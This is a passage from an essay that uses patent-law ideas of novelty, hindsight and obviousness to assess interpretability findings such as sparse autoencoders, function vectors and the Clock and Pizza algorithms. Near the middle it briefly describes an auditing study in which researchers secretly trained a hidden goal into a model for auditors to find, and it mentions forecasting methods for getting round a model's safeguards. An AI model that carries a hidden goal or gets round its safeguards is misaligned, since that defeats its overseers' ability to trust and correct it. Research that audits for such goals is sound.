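A strict version of the test would work badly for interpretability, since researchers try many things because a colleague suggested them or the code made them easy, and nobody writes those reasons down. But when a written suggestion exists, it is excellent evidence. If an earlier paper's future work section proposes the experiment, a judge doesn't have to imagine what a practitioner would have thought of, but still can't tell from the proposal how the experiment would come out.

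The EPO warns its examiners about "ex post facto" analysis because someone who already has the new idea can usually find a chain of easy-looking steps leading to it from something known. IPWatchdog's *Hindsight Bias* (2021) searched about 25,200 EPO decisions on inventive step and found the keyword "hindsight" in only 45. That count probably understates the attention the subject gets, since EPO boards often use the Latin term instead.

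Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a more practical safeguard called sequential unmasking, proposed by an English judge, Lord Justice Arnold. Lawyers first ask an expert witness what people in the field generally knew. They then show the expert the earlier documents and ask which steps would have been obvious. The expert sees the patent only after answering. This is more promising than a warning because the expert doesn't have to try to ignore the patent while answering.

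### Reading the new idea into the old paper

A judge can also mistakenly find the new idea in an old source that didn't contain it. In *Graham* the Supreme Court warned judges not to credit earlier work with an invention's own lessons. Lunney and Johnson argue that the Court made this mistake in the same opinion. When Graham rearranged the plow clamp, nobody fully knew why the new arrangement worked better. Graham's lawyer later suggested that it let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court assumed that a practitioner would already have wanted that flex, but the earlier clamps hadn't taught anybody that it was valuable.

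Fischhoff's experiments show how this can happen to a careful reader. The students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was, on a seven-point scale. They all read the same text, but the ending they believed changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who believed the British had won gave a rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

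Someone who has read "Toy Models of Superposition" may likewise think the 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues on word senses predicted that networks switch abruptly between storing and dropping a feature. The 2016 paper made no such prediction. The claim chart helps somewhat because the judge has to quote a passage for each element, but the judge can still misread the passage. A better check is to show the passage to someone who knows the field but not the later finding, and ask what it predicts. If that reader doesn't mention abrupt switches, the passage probably doesn't disclose them.

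Reading a result into an old paper is more damaging than ordinary hindsight because the finding then fails the test for novelty, and the judge never asks whether it was obvious. Ordinary hindsight makes a result seem more predictable than it was, so the judge may call it obvious.

### Collecting forecasts before release

Before publishing a result, researchers can ask other people to predict it, which patent applicants can rarely do. A research team could proceed as follows.

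1. Describe the model, the data, the intervention and the measurement, without revealing the result.
2. List outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility, including "none of these".
3. Ask practitioners outside the team to give each outcome a probability, privately and before they discuss it.
4. Publish the forecasts with their date alongside the result.

The surprise of a result that had probability *p* is

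$$S = -\log_2 p$$

measured in bits. A result that forecasters gave 0.8 carries 0.32 bits, and one they gave 0.1 carries 3.32 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Suppose Meng and colleagues had done this in 2022, before publishing their finding that restoring MLP outputs matters most in the middle layers at the subject's last token. The forecasts here are invented.

| Where restoring MLP outputs has the largest effect | Average forecast | Surprise if true (bits) |
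|---|---|---|
| Late layers, last token of the prompt | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| No clear peak | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Early layers, any token of the subject | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| Middle layers, last token of the subject | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| None of these | 0.10 | 3.32 |

The actual result would have scored 3.32 bits. That number means little alone, because a longer list makes every outcome look more surprising. If the team had split the fourth row into ten separate layers with 0.01 each, the same finding would have scored 6.64 bits. It is fairer to compare the score with the surprise the forecasters should have expected, which is the average of the last column weighted by the forecasts. That average is 2.10 bits, so the result scored 1.22 bits above it.

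Averages can also hide disagreement. If one forecaster gives a result a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02, the average probability is 0.26, which corresponds to a surprise of 1.94 bits. Averaging their separate surprises gives 3.32 bits. The team should publish the individual forecasts and set a minimum probability, such as 0.01, because a single forecast of zero would make the average surprise infinite if the result occurred.

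The forecasters haven't read everything, whereas patent law assumes its skilled practitioner has. As in sequential unmasking, the team can ask for a forecast, hand over the closest earlier papers, and ask again. If the probability given to the true result rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the surprise falls from 3.32 bits to 0.74, so most of the original surprise came from not knowing the literature. The remaining surprise is the better guide to obviousness, provided the team didn't choose only the papers that point to its own result.

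A lot of interpretability research is exploratory, and when a researcher thinks of an experiment while looking at the data, nobody can list its possible outcomes in advance. The team can instead collect forecasts before repeating the experiment on a second model. People who haven't heard about the first result can still make a prediction without hindsight.

A finding with a high surprise score can still be false. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. If practitioners rightly gave the effect a 10% chance beforehand, a positive result raises that to 64%. If they rightly gave it 80%, a positive result raises it to 98%. The more surprising finding therefore needs repeating more urgently. Forecasters may also be too pessimistic, which inflates the score. *Foresight Bias in Patent Law* describes a similar problem among patent decision-makers,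 whose excessive pessimism about the future can lead them to deny patents to good inventions.

A low score doesn't make a finding unimportant either. If nine practitioners give a result a probability of 0.95 and a prominent sceptic gives it 0.05, the average is 0.86 and the surprise is only 0.22 bits, but the experiment may still end a long argument. Patent law also treats unexpected results as evidence that an invention wasn't obvious, but the applicant usually claims the surprise after the results are known.

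### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, who had accused the interpretability field of renaming old ideas, posted ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He gave a 99% chance that the paper would include experiments in which people look at what activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense, a 95% chance that it would include edits to the model's behaviour using conveniently chosen features, and an 80% chance that it would include a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task. The other seven predictions, which he gave probabilities from 5% to 25%, were of harder and more practical results, such as finding and fixing a previously unknown flaw in the model.

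The paper appeared later that month. By Casper's assessment, it did the first three things and none of the other seven. The creator of the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* scored the paper the same way. Traders bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, and the market resolved to "no".

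Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each prediction it fulfilled and subtracted *p* for each one it didn't. The paper gained 0.26 points on the first three predictions and lost 1.00 on the other seven, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that it had fallen short of expectations.

The ten results had a total surprise of about 2.0 bits, while Casper's probabilities implied an average total of about 5.0. The total of 2.0 was the lowest possible, because the more likely answer was right every time. The paper was therefore both disappointing and unsurprising. Surprise doesn't show whether a paper did more or less than people expected, so a judge who wants to know that also needs a score like Casper's.

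Casper's predictions were public and dated, so nobody can accuse him of hindsight. But they came from a single critic, and were mostly about what Anthropic would choose to demonstrate rather than what it would find inside Claude. They are good evidence of how useful the method looked in May 2024, but little evidence of whether the features themselves were a discovery.

### Who can forecast research?

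Economists have gone further in making forecasts routine. In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued that researchers should systematically collect predictions before results come out. Readers could then see how far a result departs from what experts believed, and a finding of no effect would be more interesting if experts had expected a large one. The three economists also set up an online platform for these forecasts.

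In an earlier study, DellaVigna and Pope had 208 academic experts predict how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a simple task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Experts with more citations or higher rank did no better than the rest. This suggests that a team should ask many ordinary practitioners instead of two famous ones.

Language models can forecast results too. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test built from neuroscience abstracts. Each item pairs a real abstract with a version that has an altered result, and the task is to pick the real one. Language models averaged about 81%, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. The models were also right more often when they were more confident, which matters if their probabilities are used to measure how surprising a result is.

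Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for AI research. The forecaster was given two research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and had to predict which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on earlier results and let it search for papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs, while standard models of the time did no better than guessing. On a set of language-processing ideas, the trained system scored 64.4% and human experts 48.9%.

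The human score is a problem for measuring obviousness by surprise. If experts can't beat a coin toss, an honest forecaster among them would give each idea a probability of about 0.5, and every result would carry about one bit of surprise, whether it was routine or brilliant. Surprise is informative only when the forecasters have some skill, so a team should also test them on questions with known answers. Both studies also asked for a choice between two options, which is much easier than thinking of the right result, as a rediscovery test requires. Neither study covered claims about mechanisms inside networks.

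### Models frozen in time

Gierse and colleagues suggested asking an archived language model to solve a problem from a later patent application. Such a model could also forecast a research result from after its training cut-off, and anyone could then use the forecast to calculate how surprising the result was.

The method depends on the model's training data not containing the finding or any discussion of it. Otherwise the model may have memorized the finding, which would then look obvious, as discoveries do to people in hindsight. A result that deserved a probability of 0.1 might get 0.9, which would lower its surprise from 3.32 bits to 0.15.

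A model may already know about a finding published after its stated cut-off date. Authors often give talks or post drafts months before publication, and a web page with an old date may contain later edits. Developers may also continue training a model on newer material after the main cut-off, and a model with a search tool can look the answer up. Telling a current model to answer as if it were 2021 doesn't solve the problem, because the same kind of instruction failed with Fischhoff's students.

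Luo and colleagues checked whether their models had memorized the BrainBench abstracts and found no sign of it. Wen and colleagues tested only on ideas published after their base model's cut-off, and also tried their system on unpublished ideas, for which no paper could have been in the training data. It scored 63.6% on the unpublished ideas, well below its 77% on published ones, though the unpublished ideas may also have been harder to judge. A judge can run a similar check by comparing a model's accuracy on results from just before and just after its cut-off. If the model scores 90% on the earlier results and 60% on the later ones, memory probably explains much of the difference.

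An early cut-off causes the opposite error. If a model's training data ends in 2019, it would not include the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues, so the model would rate causal tracing as more original than any well-read researcher would have in early 2022. The judge has to supply the relevant papers published between the cut-off and the finding, and choose them without using the finding as a guide.

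## Weighing indirect evidence such as surprise, adoption and simultaneous discovery

Hindsight can change a judge's opinion of what was predictable in 2022, but not the record of what researchers wrote, tried and failed to do that year. Patent courts therefore consider such facts alongside the prior art, as the secondary considerations of the *Graham* test, which many judges now call "objective indicia". The Federal Circuit's list, as quoted by Bloomberg BNA, includes copying, long-felt need, failure of others, commercial success, unexpected results and scepticism among skilled people before the invention.

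Courts disagree about how much this evidence should count. Karshtedt (2021) reports in *Nonobviousness* that some judges use it only to rebut a case built on the prior art, while others treat it as an integral part of deciding whether an invention was obvious. Karshtedt prefers to sort all the evidence by time, separating what arose independently of the invention, usually before the filing date, from what appeared in response to it. The same division suits research, because a team has far more influence over its paper's reception than over what happened before the paper came out.

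### What happened before the finding

A long-felt need favours an invention because people who would have profited from a solution had a strong reason to look for one. But Thomas (2011), in *Secondary Considerations in Nonobviousness Analysis*, warns that the need may have lasted only because some other technology was missing. Nobody could take apart the activations of a large language model before such models existed, so the length of the need should be counted from when the models and tools became available. In interpretability, the evidence would be an earlier list of open problems. A judge should look for the need in papers by other people, since anyone can write in an introduction that the field has long needed their result.

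Failure of others is stronger evidence, because it shows that people with the same knowledge tried and failed. In research, the counterpart is a published negative result or an abandoned project, and both are scarce because researchers seldom write up failures. A team can manufacture this evidence by running a careless version of a rival method, so only failures by people who wanted to succeed should count. The inconclusive first results that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge got from a sparse autoencoder on a small language model don't qualify as failure of others, because they were an early stage of the same line of work that later succeeded. Sharkey went on to co-write one of the 2023 papers in which the method worked.

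Doubts recorded before a finding was published are hard to fake, but they are evidence of surprise only if they were about the finding itself. Someone who doubts that sparse autoencoders will make AI safe may still expect them to find interpretable directions. Collecting forecasts before the finding is released is a more systematic way to get the same evidence.

An earlier source "teaches away" from an invention if it would have discouraged a practitioner from taking that path. A stated preference for another path isn't enough. Holte and Sichelman note that courts used to treat teaching away as a secondary consideration, but it has become a central part of the main test since *KSR*. The warnings about the electrodes in Adams's battery helped save his patent. In research, the equivalent is a paper reporting that an approach fails or arguing that it can't work. Authors can game this by quoting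 a cautious sentence from another paper's limitations section. For example, Elhage and colleagues warned about using sparse coding on large models, but their concern was the compute required, which if anything suggested developing a faster encoder.

### What happened afterwards

Courts infer from commercial success that an invention wasn't obvious, because otherwise a competitor would have sold it earlier. Any of several steps in this inference can fail. The competitor may not have foreseen the demand, or the product may have sold well because of its packaging. The research counterpart is adoption, measured by citations, downloads and follow-up papers. All of these depend on publicity, and a team can raise them by releasing good software.

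Copying counts in patent law when a rival replicated a specific product instead of developing its own. Researchers publish code for others to copy, and copying it takes almost no effort, so wide use of a library mainly shows that it is well documented. Praise takes even less effort. Thomas points out that competitors may praise an invention to interest investors in their own work in the same field, and AI laboratories have similar reasons to call a shared research area exciting.

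Liu's *Fixing Secondary Considerations in Patent Obviousness Analysis* explains that courts require all this evidence to have a nexus, or link, to what is new in the claim. In *Lectrosonics v. Zaxcom* (2020), a case about wearable audio recorders, the patent owner offered evidence of long-felt need, failure of others and industry praise. The law firm Finnegan reports that the patent office's appeal board refused to presume a nexus because the owner hadn't shown that its products matched the claims closely enough. The evidence did help the owner's narrower substitute claims, which included the feature that people had praised.

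A judge can check for a nexus by asking why people cite a paper. Suppose a paper from a famous laboratory collects 400 citations in a year, while the laboratory's other papers average 300. The judge reads 50 of the citing papers, chosen at random, and finds that six use the new method while the rest only mention it in a list. That suggests about 48 of the 400 citations have a nexus (6/50 × 400). The other 352 may owe more to the laboratory's size and press coverage.

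Many people first heard of sparse autoencoders through Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. They were amused by the steering, which was already an established technique. The new element was that a dictionary learned without labels had supplied the steering direction. The publicity is poor evidence for that element, since a direction computed from labelled texts about the bridge might have produced much the same effect.

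### How often it matters in court

Holte and Sichelman recorded which factors were central to courts' reasoning in obviousness decisions from 2003 to 2013. These are the figures for decisions after *KSR*:

| Factor | District courts | Federal Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial success | 41% | 29% |
| Teaching away | 35% | 28% |
| Unexpected results or scepticism | 34% | 28% |
| Long-felt need | 32% | 20% |
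| Failed attempts by others | 18% | 8% |
| Copying | 15% | 13% |
| Praise | 11% | 9% |

In the district courts, unexpected results and teaching away were each at 19% before *KSR*. The figures don't show how often a factor changed the outcome, and they may be less reliable than they look. *Studying Nonobviousness*, by Rantanen, Kriz and Matthews, compared this dataset with another research group's and found that the two agreed more on who had won than on the reasons.

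Indirect evidence has rarely changed the result at the patent office's appeal board. Analysis Group, a consultancy, counted 82 final decisions up to June 2015 that considered commercial success, and the patent owner won on that point in two. According to Jones Day's *Objective Indicia of Non-obviousness Shine as Primary Consideration in PTAB Decision* (2017), secondary considerations of any kind had saved no more than a handful of patents in thousands of proceedings. The blog Patents Post-Grant attributes this to the nexus requirement, because owners struggle to tie a product's sales to one claimed feature. The rates may also be low because the board takes up only challenges that already look likely to succeed.

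Judges on the Federal Circuit take the evidence more seriously. In the ClassCo case (Finnegan, 2016), they held that the board should have given praise and sales some weight, but still found the claims obvious. In *The Chemours Company FC, LLC v. Daikin Industries, Ltd* (2021), they reversed a finding of obviousness, partly because the board had mishandled this evidence. Harness IP's *Failure to Give Jury Instruction on Objective Indicia After Evidence Was Presented* describes a case that needed a new trial because the judge hadn't told the jury how to use evidence of praise, copying and licensing.

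Apple's dispute with Samsung over "slide to unlock" shows that judges can weigh the same indirect evidence very differently. An earlier phone unlocked with a swipe but had no image to slide, and a wall-mounted air conditioner had a slider on its touchscreen. Apple argued that its version solved the old problem of pocket dialling, that Samsung had copied it and that it helped to sell iPhones. A panel of the Federal Circuit called this evidence weak and found the claim obvious, but the full court later called it particularly strong and upheld the patent.

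Geers (2010) argues that success, copying and praise deserve the most weight for traditional mechanical inventions and the least for computer inventions. Interpretability is much closer to computing than to mechanical invention, which is a further reason to give this evidence less weight here.

### Did sparse autoencoders give unexpected results?

Unexpected results are persuasive because an obvious step usually has the outcome people expected. The applicant has to compare the invention with the closest earlier work, and an improvement that anyone would have predicted doesn't count. Researchers can make an improvement look unexpected by choosing a weak baseline or tuning only their own method.

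In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simple alternatives. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested two abilities at two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of the eight tasks. In the detection task, a method had to recognize text containing a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of the texts were traps that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, a method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

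$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that talks enthusiastically about the bridge in perfect English but ignores the instruction scores 0, so Golden Gate Claude would have scored badly.

Prompting, which means asking the model to mention the concept, averaged 0.894 on steering, compared with 0.165 for sparse autoencoders. Even difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, reached 0.239. On detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, difference-in-means scored 0.94 and sparse autoencoders 0.70. The sparse autoencoder score rose to about 0.92 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best feature. Some of the team work on rival methods, and they introduced one of their own with the benchmark.

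In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested the method under more favorable conditions. They trained probes on 113 yes-no classification datasets in settings where a dictionary of clean concepts ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on sparse autoencoders sometimes outperformed ordinary probes on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary probes, and using validation to pick the best probe for each dataset, did not consistently improve performance.

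In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. The DeepMind group had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had good reason to want them to succeed, so its negative result deserves more weight than a rival's would. The result isn't wholly independent of Kantamneni's, because the two papers share authors.

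The group looked back on this work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay. They had predicted that a sparse, interpretable classifier would generalize better, but it mostly didn't. The results were therefore unexpected, but an inventor relying on surprise would need results that were better than expected.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum and layer, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. This shows that AxBench understated how well some features can steer, but not that someone with a particular concept in mind will find a good feature for it, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features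 that worked well. Their gains also came from adding labels, so they have a weak nexus to learning without labels, the element that sets sparse autoencoders apart.

That element matters most when nobody knows what to look for. Probes and difference-in-means both need examples of a concept. The DeepMind essay credits sparse autoencoders with several discoveries that researchers hadn't specified in advance, including internal signs of whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams of auditors also used them to look for a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. Three of the four teams found it, but those three also had access to the training data, so their success can't be attributed to the autoencoders alone.

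Kenny Peng and colleagues made the general argument in a 2025 paper, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". A related system applies sparse autoencoders to collections of text, such as headlines, to generate hypotheses about why some texts are more popular than others. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods, with far less computation. This is the best evidence that sparse autoencoders have an advantage, and it comes from the task where the method's new element should matter.

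*A Pragmatic Vision* recommends measuring progress on practical tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals favours whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. The objection has some force for a claim about a mechanism, which may be true without helping anyone steer a model. It is weaker against claims that sparse autoencoders are good at steering or detection, because those are claims about performance.

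Together, the comparisons give good reason to use a prompt or a probe for a concept that one can already name, but they have almost no bearing on whether the method is new. The claim chart showed a new combination of elements, and patent law doesn't require an invention to beat every alternative, so the method can be new even if a prompt outperforms it. The closest earlier work was the slower dictionary learning of Yun and colleagues, so the relevant test would be to run both methods on the same activations and check whether the encoder finds anything that the older algorithm misses. If it only finds similar directions faster, that is the expected result.

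### When two groups find the same thing

Simultaneous invention is the one indicator that normally counts against the inventor. If several people reach the same solution at about the same time, perhaps anyone with ordinary skill could have reached it. But the Federal Circuit has held that near-simultaneous invention by equally talented people may or may not indicate obviousness, depending on the circumstances.

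On 23 October 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues posted a paper on "function vectors", and the next day Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson posted one on "task vectors". Both papers are about how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model answers "slow" without being told that the task is opposites. Both groups found that a single vector in the model carries the task. Hendel's group copied an activation from a run with examples into a run without them, and on average recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples give. Todd's group traced the task to a small set of attention heads, added up their average outputs, and inserted the sum into prompts without examples.

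The papers overlap only in part, so a judge can count the coincidence against the claim that one vector carries the task, but not against Todd's account of which heads supply that vector. Searching for the term "task vector" would also have misled the judge, because Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had used it in 2022 for the difference between two sets of model weights.

The closeness of the dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups may have finished months apart. Hendel's paper appeared at a conference whose main deadline was in June, and Todd's at one with a September deadline. The researchers were not ordinary practitioners either. David Bau, who worked on Todd's paper, had co-authored the work on causal tracing, and Geva, who worked on Hendel's, had led the earlier work on MLP layers as key-value memories.

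Two papers on sparse autoencoders for language models came out in autumn 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted theirs on 15 September, and a team at Anthropic followed on 4 October with a study that split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The two papers were hardly independent, because Cunningham's co-author Sharkey had helped to publish early results in 2022 and Anthropic's researchers knew of them. Still, the timing suggests that applying the method to language models had become an obvious thing to try by then, which agrees with the earlier analysis of the method's parts.

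The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one researcher independently, and that many seem solitary only because the other researchers stopped once they heard the news. With Elinor Barber, he studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. The law professor Mark Lemley made a similar argument about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Lemley concluded that most famous inventions would have come soon enough without the person who got the patent.

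But Merton's examples include calculus and natural selection, which few people would call obvious. Even if a discovery didn't depend on any one genius, it could still be beyond an ordinary practitioner. New tools can also make a hard problem solvable for several strong groups at once, as activation patching and open models did for function vectors.

The historian Derek de Solla Price compared simultaneous discovery to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples are reached by no one, 368 by one person, 184 by two people and 80 by more. Of the apples reached by more than one person, 70% are reached by exactly two, close to the 68% of pairs in Merton's collection. Chance can therefore produce Merton's pattern even when more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, so the pattern doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable.

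Whether a finding was obvious depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed. If 100 groups try and each has a 2% chance, the probability that at least two succeed is about 60%. If four groups try and each has a 50% chance, it is about 69%. Simultaneous discovery is nearly as likely in the first case as in the second, but only the second finding looks obvious. A judge therefore needs to know how many groups tried, but can't see most of the ones that failed. As more researchers and AI agents work on the same models, simultaneous discoveries will become more common and will be weaker evidence of obviousness.

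A similar question arose in the dispute over the gene-editing tool CRISPR. After scientists showed in 2012 that it could cut DNA in a test tube, several groups made it work in animal or human cells within months. The University of California argued that their quick success showed the step was obvious. The patent office's appeal board disagreed, and the Federal Circuit upheld its decision in 2018. The speed showed that people had a reason to try, but not that they could have expected success before seeing the results. By the same reasoning, the two papers of October 2023 show that looking for a task inside the activations was an obvious experiment. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would have predicted finding a single vector.

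### Ranking the indicators

The ranking below is for interpretability and favours evidence that concerns the result itself and that the team couldn't easily have produced. It doesn't reflect how often courts use each factor. Unexpected results come first, although they arise after the work, because anyone with the model can rerun the comparison.

| Rank | Indicator | What would make it convincing | How easy to game |
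|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unexpected results | A well-tuned comparison with the closest earlier work, and predictions made beforehand | Moderately, with weak baselines |
| 2 | Failure of others | Published attempts by people who wanted to succeed | Hard, if others published them first |
| 3 | Teaching away | An earlier source that reports or predicts failure | Moderately, by selective quotation |
| 4 | Initial scepticism | Dated doubts about this particular result | Moderately, by choosing the doubters |
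| 5 | Simultaneous discovery (counts against) | Independent, ordinary groups, with few failed attempts | Moderately, by critics who stretch the similarity |
| 6 | Long-felt need | Other people's statements of the problem, made once the tools existed | Easy |
| 7 | Copying | Reuse of the new element when alternatives were just as convenient | Easy |
| 8 | Adoption | Citations from papers that use the new element | Very easy |
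| 9 | Praise | Specific praise from experts with nothing to gain | Very easy |

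## Testing whether the mechanism exists and differs from the old account

A finding can be new and non-obvious and still be wrong. Suppose a bug in an analysis makes one direction in a language model look like a sarcasm detector. No earlier paper describes that direction and nobody would have predicted it, so it passes both of patent law's tests. Patent examiners can easily miss this kind of error because they work from documents and seldom test whether an invention does what the applicant says. In the honeycomb case, the EPO board left the proof to the applicants partly because the office couldn't run comparative tests. Researchers who study open models can run such tests, so a judge should expect them to show that any claimed mechanism exists in the network and differs from the older account of the same behaviour.

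### Accounts that differ only in words

An account of a mechanism predicts what the network will do when somebody interferes with it. For an intervention *i*, such as setting a neuron to zero, and an output *y*, such as the next word, the prediction is a probability distribution, P(*y* | do(*i*)). The "do" is notation from causal inference, and means that the experimenter forces the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Let τ be a translation that turns interventions described in the new terms into interventions described in the old ones. The new account is a relabeling if some τ gives

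$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid do(i)) = P_{\text{old}}(y \mid do(\tau(i))) \quad \text{for every feasible } i$$

If the accounts disagree about some feasible intervention, the judge should ask somebody to run it.

Suppose a paper reports a "doubt gate" that makes a model hedge its answers, and an older paper had already reported that attention head 7 does this. If "close the gate" means "set head 7 to zero", and the two accounts predict the same results for this and every other intervention on the gate, then the gate is head 7 under another name. But the new paper may add that the gate works only through one later MLP layer, while the old paper claimed that the head acts on the output directly. Cutting the connection between the head and that layer would distinguish the two accounts. Say the new account predicts a confident answer on 90% of prompts after the cut, and the old one on 30%. If the model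 answers confidently on 8 of 10 independent prompts, the evidence favours the new account by (0.9/0.3)⁸ × (0.1/0.7)², or about 134 to 1.

The translation between the account and the network has to be simple, and the judge should choose it before seeing the results. A flexible enough translation can do the computation itself and match almost any account to almost any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which causal abstraction, a method that relies on such translations, produced explanations even for random networks.

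Sometimes the new account predicts the result of an intervention and the old one doesn't. The new account is then more specific, though it doesn't contradict the old one. The extra prediction belongs in the claim chart as a separate element.

A researcher should also test an intervention at several strengths, because the claim that a direction means X implies that more of the direction gives more X. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Someone who had tried this vector at only one strength would have concluded that it stood for one task. Two other vectors each steered well for a task of their own, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

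### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues told apart two mechanisms that give the same answers. They studied small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2, and their networks did the same with 59 numbers. Neel Nanda and others had already found a network that solved this task by placing the numbers around circles and adding them by rotation. Zhong and colleagues called that algorithm the Clock. If the numbers *a* and *b* sit at angles θₐ and θ_b, the network multiplies their coordinates:

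$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

In the second algorithm, the Pizza, the network also places the numbers on a circle but then averages the two points. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

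A probe would find circles in both kinds of network, so distinguishing them requires another test, which the first factor in the midpoint formula provides. When the two numbers are far apart on the circle, this factor puts the midpoint close to the centre, which lowers the Pizza's confidence in its answer. On a 12-hour clock, the factor is 0.71 for the pair 0 and 3 but only 0.26 for 0 and 5. The Clock's confidence should be the same for every pair. Zhong and colleagues measured how much a network's confidence depended on the distance between the two numbers.

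They also measured whether a small change to either number's embedding had the same effect on the output. It should in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two points. A larger change shows how the Clock differs. On a 12-hour clock, 0 sits at (1, 0) and 3 sits at (0, 1). Adding 0.5 to the second coordinate of the first point and subtracting 0.5 from the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The midpoint hasn't moved, so the Pizza still outputs 3. The Clock's multiplication now gives (−0.25, 0.5), which lies at about 117°, and the nearest number is 4. No translation between the two accounts can reconcile those predictions, so the Pizza is a new mechanism by the criterion above.

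Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while networks whose attention always weighted both numbers equally learned the Pizza. Some networks ran several such algorithms in parallel. Each account therefore described only some of the networks, so demonstrating a mechanism in one network doesn't show how networks in general do the task.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

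*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its average activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. At the usual 5% threshold, 240 tests on noise would produce about 12 such correlations, and standard corrections for multiple testing should remove them.

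A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't eliminate every such result. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network gives each word its own fixed pattern, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "awful". The activations do contain the information the probe uses, but that doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

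Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same weakness. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, so interpretable features alone are poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

The remedy is to run the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights and compare the results. Suppose a probe scores 85% on the trained model and averages 72% on 20 random copies, none of which reaches 85%. The trained model beats that average by 13 percentage points, far less than the 35 points by which it beats a coin toss. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so a serious test needs more copies. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied a formal test of this kind to probing, some discoveries disappeared and the effects in standard analyses shrank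 considerably. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, or use a checkpoint from partway through training to see when the result appears.

Passing this test shows only that training put something there, and several different accounts may still fit it.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

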